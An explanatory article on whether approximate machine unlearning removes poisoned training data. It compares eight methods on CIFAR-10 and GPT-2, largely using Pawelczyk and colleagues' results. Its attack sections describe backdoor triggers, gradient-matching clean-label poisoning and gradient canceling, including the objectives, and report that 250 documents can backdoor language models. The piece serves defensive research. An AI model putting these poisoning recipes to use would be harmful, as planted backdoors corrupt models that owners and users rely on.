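# Approximate unlearning of poisoned training data when every poisoned example is known

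## What is poisoned data, and what would it mean to remove its effects?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model with less computation than retraining it without them. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) gave eight unlearning methods every poisoned example in the training data. None of the methods reliably removed the poison's effects, though some partly worked against particular attacks, sometimes with a large loss of accuracy.

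A model of the kind they studied is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that training sets. For each training example, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. For a picture of a cat, the loss is high if the model gives the label "cat" a low probability and close to zero if it gives "cat" a high one. Gradient descent lowers the average loss in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss on that batch fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. In symbols, θ ← θ − ηg, where θ is the weights, g is the gradient and η is the step size. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained their image classifier for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection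 whose training set holds 50,000 small pictures in ten classes.

Training makes an example's influence hard to delete. Each step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, so an example in an early batch affects every later gradient. Its influence spreads through the weights and mixes with that of every other example, so deleting the example from the dataset does not change the trained model. Unlearning starts by dividing the training data into a forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else.

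Much of the interest in unlearning comes from privacy law, which lets people demand the deletion of their data. Removing the effects of poisoned data is another often-cited use. It is a demanding test of unlearning because the attacker designed the data to affect the model well beyond the poisoned examples themselves.

### Four kinds of poison

Data poisoning means altering part of a training set so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker needs only a way to get altered examples into the data, not access to the finished model.

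A backdoor is a learned rule that produces the attacker's output whenever a trigger appears in the input. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) built one by turning 0.3% of the pixels white at the bottom right of some training images (about three pixels in a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image) and relabelling those images as class zero. A model trained on the result classifies ordinary images normally but assigns class zero to images with the white patch. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report that as few as 250 malicious documents put a backdoor into language models of both 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had more than 20 times as much training data. The backdoor made the models output gibberish after a trigger string (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic, which took part in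 the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model put one particular test input, such as a certain photograph of a truck, in a different class without using a trigger. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' image version, the attacker slightly alters 750 training pictures from that other class and leaves their labels unchanged, so someone inspecting them would find nothing mislabelled. The model still classifies other trucks correctly, so the attack is hard to notice from overall accuracy.

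Indiscriminate poisoning aims to make a model perform badly. Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned 750, 1,000 or 1,250 of the CIFAR-10 training images, at most 2.5% of the set. Test accuracy was 81.67%, 77.20% and 69.62%, respectively, compared with 89.24% for the best model they retrained on clean data. They did not limit how much each poisoned image could be altered, and they concede that such an attack may not be realistic. It is still a fair test of unlearning because the damage is large and easy to measure.

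Gaussian poisoning is more of an auditing tool than an attack. The auditor adds random noise, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, to some training inputs and records the noise added to each. The noise barely affects accuracy, but gradient descent leaves a faint trace of it in the weights. The auditor can later test whether the model's responses correlate with the recorded noise more than expected by chance. If they do after unlearning, some influence of the noisy examples remains, even if the model appears to behave normally.

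### The retrained model as the standard

Removing the effects of these examples is usually defined by comparison with a retrained model, which is produced by running the same training procedure from scratch on the retain set alone. Unlearning has succeeded if the updated model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from the retrained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "machine unlearning" should cover only this kind of removal.

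The starting weights and the order of the examples vary randomly between training runs, so even two retrainings on the same data end in different weights. The formal definition from Yoon and colleagues therefore compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as retraining. It is approximate if some chosen distance between the two distributions stays below a chosen tolerance. The distance may concern the weights themselves or only the models' behaviour.

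After unlearning poisoned data, a model should give pictures with the white patch the same labels as the retrained model does. Its test accuracy should return to the retrained model's level, and any correlation with the recorded noise should fall to chance. For targeted poisoning, it should misclassify the chosen photographs about as often as the retrained model does. That rate need not be zero, because a clean classifier with 89% accuracy misclassifies roughly one picture in nine.

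Poor performance on the forget set is not a reliable sign that the updated model has forgotten those examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues give three counterexamples to the assumption that a model should fail on an example it has forgotten.

- Suppose the forget set is an entire class, every cat in CIFAR-10. The retrained model has had no examples with the label "cat", so it should fail on all of them, and low accuracy is what one hopes to see.
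- Suppose instead that the forget set is a random sample of clean images. Thousands of similar pictures remain, so the retrained model should get most of the forgotten ones right. A method that drives accuracy on them towards zero has moved away from the standard.
- Suppose the forget set consists of examples that the original model already got wrong. Nobody can say in advance what the retrained model will do with these, and the original model's accuracy on them was zero before any unlearning took place.

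The meaning of a low score on the poisoned examples depends on the attack. The relabelled images in a backdoor attack carry false labels, so a clean model should disagree with most of them, and a low score would be a good sign. The altered pictures in targeted poisoning carry true labels, which a clean model should mostly agree with, so a low score would be a bad sign. Yoon and colleagues point out that the test can also mislead with language models. A model that refuses every question about the forgotten material scores close to perfect "forgetting" but behaves quite unlike a retrained model, which might well give a partly correct answer.

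Judging unlearning against a retrained model has drawn criticism. Retraining a frontier language model just for comparison is often infeasible, and a retrained model may still produce the "forgotten" content if copies or paraphrases remain in the retain set. Yoon and colleagues respond that a stated proxy can replace the missing reference, and that it is acceptable for a model to retain a fact it can learn from permitted data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) raises a more troubling objection by showing that, for certain tasks, a system that imitates perfect retraining lets someone who controls only a few data points reconstruct almost the whole dataset by issuing deletion requests.

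That is a serious matter for privacy, but it has little bearing on whether a backdoor is gone. The retrained model is the most suitable standard when the removed data is poison, because removing poison should make the model better on the inputs the attacker spoiled. The retrained model is then both the correct comparison and the model the owner wants. Removing honest data usually makes a model somewhat worse, so in that case the owner may not want the retrained model.

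### When every poisoned example is known

Retraining on the retain set is the best comparison only if that set is clean, which depends on how much of the poison the owner has found. Under full identification, the forget set contains every poisoned example, so retraining on the remaining data removes the poison's influence because no poisoned data is used. Goel and colleagues describe the remaining problem as computational: getting the same result with less computation.

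Partial identification is a different and harder problem because the undiscovered poison stays in the retain set, so a model retrained on that set learns from it again. Goel and colleagues tested this with their white-patch backdoor by planting 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, 1% of the training set, and varying the share that the developer had found. When the developer had found fewer than 80% of them, retraining from scratch without the discovered images brought no improvement on triggered pictures. Somewhat more than 100 leftover images among nearly 50,000 were therefore enough to keep the backdoor working.

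Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, call the share of corrupted data that has been found the "discovery rate". They explain that because all the triggered images share one visual pattern and one label, a model can learn the association from a handful and apply it to every other picture with the patch. Random labelling mistakes have no common pattern, so the ones a developer misses do little harm beyond the mislabelled examples themselves. With a backdoor, the developer has a statistical problem as well as a computational one, because they must use the known poison as evidence about poison that nobody has found.

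Real developers will mostly be in this second position. Pawelczyk and colleagues nevertheless gave every method the complete list of poisoned examples and a clean retain set. This makes their negative result stronger, because missing information cannot explain a method's failure.

### Exact, certified and uncertified unlearning

Retraining is the simplest form of exact unlearning. Other exact methods require less computation because they organise the original training so that each example affects only part of the system, and only that part has to be retrained after a deletion. But Goel and colleagues note that these methods become much less efficient as the number of deletions grows. Retraining a large model is also expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's large language model Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. An owner who finds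 a few hundred poisoned documents after such a run has good reason to look for a cheaper option than retraining.

Certified unlearning accepts an approximation but proves a bound on it. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, use a definition borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. It compares the unlearning procedure with a reference procedure that has no access to the forget set. For every possible set S of resulting models,

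Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model in S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero the distributions are identical, which is what retraining achieves. To see what a weaker bound buys, let S be the set of models that obey a certain backdoor trigger. If the reference procedure yields such a model 1% of the time, and ε is 1 with a negligible δ, then the unlearned model obeys the trigger at most about 2.7% of the time. The bound covers any backdoor, including ones nobody has thought to test for.

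Such proofs have been hard to get for deep networks. Many earlier ones assume a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, for which one can calculate how far the lowest point moves when some examples are removed. The loss of a deep network is not convex. Other proofs drop convexity but require the loss to be smooth, which rules out many common network designs. Koloskova and colleagues avoid both assumptions by training further on the retain set while capping the size of each update and adding enough random noise to mask whatever the forget set contributed.

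The noise can also greatly reduce the model's accuracy. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) ran this method on a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Test accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 further steps of ordinary training. The certificate remained valid throughout because it only guarantees that the model is close to a retrained model put through the same noise, which may be just as useless. Dolgova and Stich lost much less accuracy by adding noise to one block of weights at a time, but their guarantee then depends on an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained weights.

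Most unlearning methods used on deep networks are uncertified. They adjust the trained weights in some plausible way, for instance by continuing to train on the retain set, and the evidence for them comes from experiments. Koloskova and colleagues grant that such further training may produce some forgetting in practice, but without the capping and the noise it has no guarantee of the kind they define. Pawelczyk and colleagues studied eight methods, all uncertified as applied there. Each could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training, since a method that needs as much as retraining has no purpose. Pawelczyk and colleagues call that limit generous, and at the scale of Grok 4 it would cost about $49 million.

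## How do approximate unlearning methods try to remove known examples?

Each method is limited to 10% of the original training computation. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained their image classifier, a standard 18-layer network called ResNet-18, for 100 epochs, so the limit allowed ten epochs of unlearning. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million parameters, on film reviews for ten epochs, which allowed one epoch of unlearning. The poison entered only during fine-tuning, so GPT-2's far larger original training does not count towards the limit.

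They took the idea of a limit, which ensures that unlearning takes much less computation than retraining, from a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They also tried lower limits of 4%, 6% and 8%. The competition's own limit was more lenient, at roughly 20% of the time that retraining takes, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* by its organisers, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024). A method that fails at 10% might therefore still succeed within a limit that other researchers accept.

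The limit also restricts some methods much more than others. If the attacker has poisoned 750 pictures, one epoch on the retain set covers 49,250 pictures, while one pass over the forget set covers 750. A method that trains only on the forget set could make more than 600 passes with the compute of ten ordinary epochs, though it would probably ruin the model long before that.

In the formulas below, θ and η are again the weights and the step size, L_R(θ) and L_F(θ) are the average losses on the retain and forget sets, and ∇ denotes a gradient. Every method starts from the poisoned model.

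### Training only on the retain set

Gradient descent (GD) continues the original training without the poisoned examples:

θ ← θ − η∇L_R(θ).

GD is based on the idea that a small forget set hardly changes which weights give the lowest average loss, so a few epochs should be enough to move from the best weights for the full dataset to the best weights for the retain set. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite earlier proofs of this for convex models and some simple non-convex ones. They ran GD with a step size of 0.001 for two to ten epochs.

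GD only reduces the loss on clean examples, so it can remove a poison only if the poison raises that loss. A backdoor doesn't have to raise it, because no clean picture has the white patch. A network can therefore respond to the trigger and still have a low loss on the whole retain set. Indiscriminate poisoning probably gives GD more to correct, because it makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures.

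Noisy gradient descent (NGD) adds a fresh random number to every component of the gradient at every step:

θ ← θ − η(∇L_R(θ) + ξ), with ξ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

Pawelczyk and colleagues set σ² to 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶ and otherwise used the same settings as for GD. By this formula, the noise in a single step typically moves a weight by about a millionth or less. These shifts accumulate over thousands of steps but partly cancel.

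NGD resembles the certified method of Koloskova and colleagues, which also adds noise during further training, but adding noise doesn't by itself provide a guarantee. *Langevin Unlearning* (2024), a theory of unlearning by noisy gradient descent, assumes that the owner also trained the original model with noise. The stronger the privacy guarantee from that training, the fewer unlearning steps are needed. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe no such noise in their original training, and without it, NGD depends on the poison's effect being more fragile than the network's ordinary abilities. The noise disturbs both, and the gradient on clean examples then restores only what the network needs to fit those examples.

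The other two methods in this group change only part of the network. In an image classifier, early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these features into evidence for a class. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) proposed changing only the last k layers in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*. Pawelczyk and colleagues set k to 3.

- CFk continues to train the last k layers on the retain set. The letters stand for "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of networks to lose what they learned early in training. Its update is the same as GD's, restricted to the weights in those layers.
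- EUk, for "exact unlearning", first discards the weights in the last k layers and replaces them with new starting values. It then trains those layers from scratch on the retain set.

The symbol k can mean different things in different papers. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the number of frozen early layers, so a larger k means less retraining.

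CFk has the same weakness as GD and less freedom to change the model. EUk is more drastic. Its new layers start with a high loss, so the clean data produces large gradients, and nothing in that data links the white patch to class zero. The backdoor can still return if the frozen layers turn a white patch into features that resemble those of a real class-zero picture, because the new layers would learn from clean examples alone to classify such features as class zero. The word "exact" is therefore too strong, since the retrained layers take their input from layers that learned from poisoned examples.

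Both methods work only if the poison's influence sits mainly in the last k layers. Goel and colleagues, who proposed the methods, had reason to doubt that it does. They swapped the labels of some pictures between two classes, trained a network on the result and tried to unlearn the confusion. Unlearning only the final layer removed a small fraction of the information about the mislabelled pictures, and the early layers still carried some of it. The compute limit is also a problem for EUk, because its new layers get ten epochs to learn what the old ones learned in 100.

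### Pushing against the forget set

The four methods above use the list of poisoned examples only to leave them out. Gradient ascent (GA) trains on nothing else, and it raises the loss:

θ ← θ + η∇L_F(θ).

Pawelczyk and colleagues trace the idea of undoing part of training to a 2021 proposal by Graves and colleagues to store every training update and later reverse those that used the forget set. Storing all the updates of a large model takes too much memory, so current versions compute new gradients on the forget set, starting from the finished model. These gradients differ from the original ones, which were computed at different weights. Kurmanji and colleagues point out that even reversing the stored updates can leave the model far from one retrained without the forget set, because the poisoned updates also altered all the later ones.

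GA also has no natural stopping point, because the loss it increases has no maximum. The usual loss for a classifier is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. Lowering p from 0.99 to 0.01 raises the loss from about 0.01 to 4.6, and lowering it to one in a million raises the loss to 13.8. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that once a simple classifier has stopped predicting the label, the gradient settles at a roughly constant size, so each further step moves the weights about as far as the last one. In language models they observed "catastrophic collapse", in which general performance quickly drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they found no clear pattern in when to stop. Pawelczyk and colleagues used step sizes of 0.000005 to 0.00001 for GA, 100 to 200 times smaller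 than for GD.

GA is also limited in which parts of a model it can change. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses GA in linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. The gradient for one example is a multiple of that example's input, so GA can change the weights only along combinations of the forgotten inputs and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. The paper also compares two models trained on the same datasets in opposite orders. GA made their predictions diverge exponentially, so after enough steps at most one of them could be close to the retrained model.

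Gradient ascent can thus succeed only if the poison's damage lies in directions that the gradients of the poisoned examples cover, and if the owner stops at the right moment. Its effect also depends on whether the poisoned examples are labelled correctly. Raising the loss on a backdoor's false labels at least starts in a sensible direction, but in targeted poisoning the pictures are correctly labelled, so gradient ascent trains the network to misclassify them.

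NegGrad+, which appears as "NGP" in Pawelczyk and colleagues' figures, combines GA with GD. It minimises

βL_R(θ) − (1 − β)L_F(θ),

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The first term limits the collapse, because damage to the model's performance on clean examples now raises the objective. Kurmanji and colleagues, who introduced this version, warn that a small β makes training blow up quickly, and they used 0.9999 for their larger experiments. Pawelczyk and colleagues used 0.999. With 750 poisoned pictures among 50,000, this gives each poisoned picture about one-fifteenth of the weight of a clean one, so the method is much closer to GD than its formula may suggest.

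For NegGrad+ to work, the network must be able to lose the poison's effect while still fitting the clean data. But a large network can also lower the objective by memorising the 750 poisoned pictures as exceptions. It would then label those pictures differently but could still respond to the trigger in a new picture. The method works only if training against the known examples also removes the general rule the network learned from them.

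SCRUB, also from Kurmanji and colleagues, replaces the labels on the forget set with the original model's own answers. A frozen copy of the poisoned model acts as the "teacher", and a second copy, the "student", is the one that changes. The method measures their disagreement on an example by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q),

where p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities and the sum runs over the classes. It is zero when the two agree completely. Writing D_R and D_F for the average divergence on the retain and forget sets, the student minimises

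αD_R(θ) + γL_R(θ) − D_F(θ).

The first term keeps the student close to the teacher on clean examples, the second keeps it accurate on them, and the third drives it away from the teacher on poisoned ones. Pawelczyk and colleagues print this objective without the weights α and γ, but list their values as 0.999 and 0.99. They also list a β of 0.001, which appears in neither version of the formula. It may scale the third term, as 1 − β scales the forget-set term in NegGrad+.

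Minimising the three terms together made the loss oscillate, so Kurmanji and colleagues alternate between one epoch on the forget set to increase disagreement and one on the retain set to restore performance. They finish with extra epochs on the retain set.

SCRUB uses the poisoned model as its teacher, so the teacher's answers on clean examples must also be worth copying. They mostly are after a backdoor attack, since the retained pictures do not contain the trigger. After indiscriminate poisoning, the teacher's probabilities on clean pictures may reflect the damage, and the first term would then help to preserve it. Another problem is that the third term favours any answer that differs from the teacher's, whether or not a retrained model would give it.

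Kurmanji and colleagues designed SCRUB to produce the highest possible error on the forget set. This suits examples with false labels, but on correctly labeled examples the error can exceed that of a retrained model. They therefore added a "rewinding" step for privacy uses. The owner saves the weights after each epoch and, after the last one, measures the model's error on new examples of the same kind as the forgotten ones. The owner then restores the saved weights whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe only the version without rewinding.

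### A bounded alternative for language models

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed to avoid collapse, is not among the eight that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested. It adapts a technique for training language models on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats each forgotten text as a rejected response and does without the preferred one. Let r be the probability that the current model gives to the forgotten response, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

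(2/β) log(1 + r^β).

Here β is a positive number that sets how quickly the pressure fades, and it is unrelated to the β in NegGrad+. The expression falls as the response becomes less likely but never goes below zero, whereas GA's objective has no lower limit.

The gradients show the difference more clearly. NPO's gradient for each example is GA's gradient multiplied by

W = 2r^β / (r^β + 1).

At the start r is 1, so W is 1 and the two methods take the same step. Once the response has fallen to 1% of its original probability, W is about 0.02 with β = 1, so that example hardly changes the model under NPO. With β = 0.1, W is still about 0.77, and as β approaches zero NPO becomes GA. In a simple logistic regression model, Zhang and colleagues proved that GA moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number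 of steps.

The bound on NPO's loss slows collapse and makes the stopping point less critical. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on invented biographies, NPO combined with a loss on the retain set kept a language model fluent where GA produced gibberish. But NPO's objective is still lowest when the forgotten response has zero probability, and a retrained model might give that response a moderate probability. NPO also gets all its information about the poison from gradients on the forget set. Yu and colleagues found that its results on language models, like those of GA, depend on the order of the original training. Even with the bound, NPO, like GA, can therefore remove a poison only if the examples' gradients match the damage the poison caused.

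### Shrinking selected weights

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) does no further training. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) starts from the idea that some weights in a large network matter a great deal for a few training examples and little for the rest. If SSD can find the weights that matter mainly for the forget set, shrinking them should remove those examples' influence and leave general abilities intact.

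To measure how much weight i matters for a dataset D, SSD uses a quantity from statistics, the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

I_D,i = the average over D of (∂ log p(y|x, θ) / ∂θ_i)².

The derivative measures how much a small change in the weight affects the probability of the example's label y given its input x. Squaring it stops positive and negative effects from cancelling.

Setting every weight with any importance for the forget set to zero would destroy the model, because most weights have some importance for both sets. SSD therefore compares two averages, I_F,i for the forget set and I_S,i for the whole training set. If I_F,i is greater than αI_S,i, it applies

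θ_i ← min(λI_S,i / I_F,i, 1) · θ_i,

and otherwise it leaves the weight alone. The number α sets how specialised a weight must be before SSD touches it, and λ sets how gently SSD shrinks it. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight that matters 20 times as much for the forget set as for the training set shrinks to a twentieth of its value. One that matters five times as much does not change.

In the original method, the comparison set is the whole training set, including the poison, though Pawelczyk and colleagues describe it as "the remaining dataset" in one place and "the deletion set" in another. Foster and colleagues chose the whole set so that an owner can compute I_S once, keep the result and discard the data. They argue that a small forget set barely affects the average, which is true for most weights but not for the most specialised ones. If the poison makes up 1.5% of the data, I_F,i can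 be at most about 67 times I_S,i, even for a weight that no clean example uses. With λ = 1, SSD would therefore shrink such a weight to 1.5% of its value rather than to zero.

Pawelczyk and colleagues report that SSD changed more weights as they raised the selection parameter α, but in SSD's formula a higher α selects fewer weights. It is therefore unclear which settings they tested.

SSD works only if the poison's effect depends on weights that the clean data hardly uses. If the network recognises the trigger with the same weights it uses for ordinary pictures, SSD must either spare them or damage both functions. SSD also cannot teach the network anything, and Goel and colleagues' 2022 paper explains that this can be necessary. Suppose half the pictures in each of two classes carry the other class's label. A network can memorise them all, but it will do little better than guess on new pictures.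 It would do well after retraining on the correctly labelled half, so successful unlearning has to supply a distinction the original model never learned. Shrinking weights is better suited to breaking a rule than to supplying one. This fits the later finding by Goel and colleagues that SSD could remove a white-patch backdoor but failed completely when two classes had swapped labels.

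## What happens in image classifiers when every poisoned image is supplied?

In experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues, no method restored a poisoned image classifier to the level of a retrained model, but how far the methods fell short depended on the attack. Further training on clean images did little or nothing against targeted poisoning, but within ten epochs it recovered 80% to 87% of the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poisoning.

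Both attacks were on the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and the results are averages over eight runs. The evidence on repairing visible damage comes from these two attacks, because the image experiments did not include pixel-trigger backdoors and the Gaussian poison barely changes accuracy.

### How gradient matching works

The targeted attack uses gradient matching, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in 2021 under the name *Witches' Brew*. Suppose the attacker wants a network to classify one photograph of a truck as a bird. The attacker could add that photograph to the training data with the label "bird", but anyone who looked at it would notice the mistake. Gradient matching has a similar effect on the network's training but uses pictures of birds that keep their correct label. *Delta-Influence* (2024) calls this kind of attack "clean-label".

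Ideally, the attacker would search for the alterations that make a network mislabel the truck after training on them. Testing even one candidate this way takes a complete training run, so the attacker uses a shortcut. They train one network on clean data and keep its weights fixed. At those weights they compute g_T, the gradient of the loss on the truck with the label "bird". Then they take 750 bird pictures and adjust the pixels until the sum of those pictures' gradients, G, points in the same direction as g_T. The quantity they minimise is

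φ = 1 − ⟨g_T, G⟩ / (‖g_T‖ ‖G‖).

Here ⟨g_T, G⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients (the sum of the products of their matching components), and ‖·‖ is the length of a gradient. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so φ is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite.

A short calculation shows why alignment is enough. A training step on the poisoned pictures moves the weights from θ to θ − ηG. For a small step, this changes the loss on the mislabelled truck by about

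−η⟨g_T, G⟩,

which is negative whenever the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees. As the network learns that the altered birds are birds, it also moves towards calling the truck a bird. The truck itself never appears in the training data.

The attacker begins with random alterations and improves them in small steps. After each step they limit the change in each pixel value to at most 16, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They repeat the search from several random starts and keep the alterations with the lowest φ. The attacker must know the clean training data, the network's design and the training procedure.

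Even so, the attack is unreliable. It failed on 71.2% of the 100 targets that Pawelczyk and colleagues chose, so they could judge unlearning only on the remaining 29 or so. (The fractional number of failures suggests that 71.2% is an average over several runs.) One likely reason is that the gradients match only at the weights of the attacker's network. The victim's network starts from different weights and passes through many others during training, and at those weights the same images may push the network in other directions.

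### Unlearning the targeted attack

None of the eight methods brought the misclassification rate on the targets down to that of a retrained model.

- GD, CFk and EUk, which train only on clean pictures, mostly kept their test accuracy but brought minimal or no improvement on the targets.
- NegGrad+ never came close to removing the poison, and SCRUB failed completely in the judgement of Pawelczyk and colleagues.
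- GA did reduce the attack's effect, but test accuracy fell by well over ten points.
- NGD and SSD also left the poison in place.

Pawelczyk and colleagues say in one passage that GA "succeeds" in removing targeted poison from the image classifier, and in another that it is only "somewhat effective". The second description seems more accurate, though it may still overstate the result. All the poisoned images in the example above are correctly labelled birds, so GA trains the network to stop labelling images "bird". A network that hardly ever uses that label will no longer give it to the truck, whether or not the poison still influences the network.

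The loss of accuracy is consistent with this. A clean classifier gets about 89% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, and each class makes up a tenth of them, so a network that stopped predicting "bird" would lose about nine points. GA lost more than that, so it may have corrected the predictions on the targets partly by damaging the classifier in general. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from the attacker's chosen class would help show how much of the improvement came about this way.

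With only 29 usable targets, each picture changes the result by about 3.5 percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little unless they recur across runs. Selecting only the targets on which the attack worked also biases the results. Training is partly random, and some of the attacks probably succeeded narrowly, on pictures that another training run on the same poisoned data would have classified correctly. Almost any disturbance to the weights could correct some of these errors, which would make an unlearning method look better than it is.

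The methods that train on clean pictures achieved almost nothing even with the help of this bias, which strengthens the negative result. The bias is also another reason to doubt GA's result, since GA disturbed the weights more than most methods did.

The length of the original training is also uncertain. Pawelczyk and colleagues give it as 100 epochs when they report the results, but as 40 when they describe how they built the attack. If 40 is correct, ten epochs of unlearning is a quarter of the original training rather than a tenth, and the methods would have failed even with a much larger share than the researchers intended.

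### How gradient canceling works

For the indiscriminate attack, Pawelczyk and colleagues used gradient canceling, which their co-author Yiwei Lu had published with other colleagues in 2023. The attacker first chooses the bad network they want the victim to end up with. A procedure called GradPC searches within a set distance of a trained network's weights for the weights, θ_low, that give the lowest test accuracy.

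Ordinary training would not stay at θ_low. The network does badly there, so the clean pictures have a sizeable average gradient, g_C, and gradient descent would move the weights away. The attacker prevents this by adjusting the pixels of the poisoned pictures until their average gradient at θ_low, g_P, offsets the clean one. They minimise

½‖g_C + g_P‖².

If this reaches zero, the two gradients cancel and training that arrives at θ_low stops there. In practice the gradients don't cancel exactly, and the victim's training may never pass near θ_low, but the attack can still do a lot of damage.

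The poisoned pictures have to be extreme because there are few of them. With 750 poisoned pictures, clean ones outnumber them by about 66 to one. If every picture counts equally in training, the average poisoned gradient must be about 66 times as large as the average clean gradient to cancel it. The formula above, as Pawelczyk and colleagues print it, leaves out this weighting. Small changes to a picture rarely have so large an effect, so the attack needs changes of unlimited size. Such changes can push pixel values far outside the range of any photograph, and a simple filter would catch those pictures.

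### How much accuracy came back

The table below gives test accuracy, in per cent, after ten epochs. The bottom row gives the best result from retraining on clean data, with a single figure for all three attack sizes.

| | 750 poisoned | 1,000 poisoned | 1,250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 81.67 | 77.20 | 69.62 |
| GD | 87.71 | 87.57 | 86.69 |
| SCRUB | 85.48 | 85.45 | 84.15 |
| CFk | 71.20 | 72.69 | 63.80 |
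| EUk | 49.90 | 50.65 | 43.26 |
| GA and NegGrad+ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Retrained model | 89.24 | 89.24 | 89.24 |

With 750 poisoned images, the attack lowered accuracy by 89.24 − 81.67 = 7.57 points. GD recovered 87.71 − 81.67 = 6.04 of those points, or 80%. By the same calculation, it recovered 86% with 1,000 poisoned images and 87% with 1,250.

The share rises because the larger attacks left more accuracy to recover, not because GD works better against them. GD ended near 87% accuracy in every case, and its gap to the retrained model grew from 1.53 points with 750 poisoned pictures to 2.55 with 1,250. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, a gap of 1.53 points is about 150 extra mistakes.

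This is still far better than GD's result against targeted poisoning, as expected, since GD corrects only errors on clean pictures. *MUBox* (2025), which also tested unlearning on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with the poisoned data already identified, reports similar differences, with success varying significantly by the type and setting of the attack.

SCRUB recovered 50% of the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned images, 69% with 1,000 and 74% with 1,250. Neither SCRUB nor GD matched the retrained model, but both undid a substantial part of the damage, and GD did better. These results do not support the sharp contrast that Pawelczyk and colleagues draw when they write that SCRUB "completely fails to mitigate targeted or indiscriminate data poisoning" but credit GD with successfully alleviating the indiscriminate attack.

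The figures for shorter runs show where the two methods part ways.

| Epochs | Retraining | GD, 750 poisoned | SCRUB, 750 poisoned | GD, 1,250 poisoned | SCRUB, 1,250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.04 | 83.67 | 83.72 | 83.48 | 82.67 |
| 4 | 88.23 | 85.86 | 85.31 | 85.37 | 83.97 |
| 6 | 88.79 | 86.81 | 85.39 | 86.11 | 84.07 |
| 8 | 89.14 | 87.31 | 85.46 | 86.45 | 84.17 |
| 10 | 89.24 | 87.71 | 85.48 | 86.69 | 84.15 |

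With 750 poisoned images, SCRUB was level with GD after two epochs. It gained less than 0.2 points between the fourth and tenth epochs, while GD kept improving to the end. SCRUB may have plateaued because it trains the model to stay close to the poisoned teacher's answers.

CFk and EUk ended with lower accuracy than the poisoned models they started from. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that these two methods "make the attack even stronger", but a simpler explanation for EUk's result is that its new layers had not finished training. With 750 poisoned images, its accuracy was 29.31% after two epochs and 49.90% after ten, when it was still rising by more than a percentage point per epoch.

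Lack of training time cannot be the full explanation, though, because EUk mostly kept its accuracy in the same ten epochs after targeted poisoning. The indiscriminate attack may have done more damage to the early layers, which EUk leaves frozen, or the step size may have been too small. The caption of the results table says the search for the best step size covered 0.000001 to 0.00005, whereas the study's list of settings gives 0.001 for GD. If the caption's range applied to every method, larger steps might have improved the results for both GD and EUk.

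The drop in accuracy under CFk is harder to explain, because CFk discards none of the poisoned model's weights. With 750 poisoned images, accuracy fell from 81.67% to 68.09% in the first two epochs and then rose by only three percentage points. Damage in the frozen layers could explain why accuracy recovered so little, but not why it fell.

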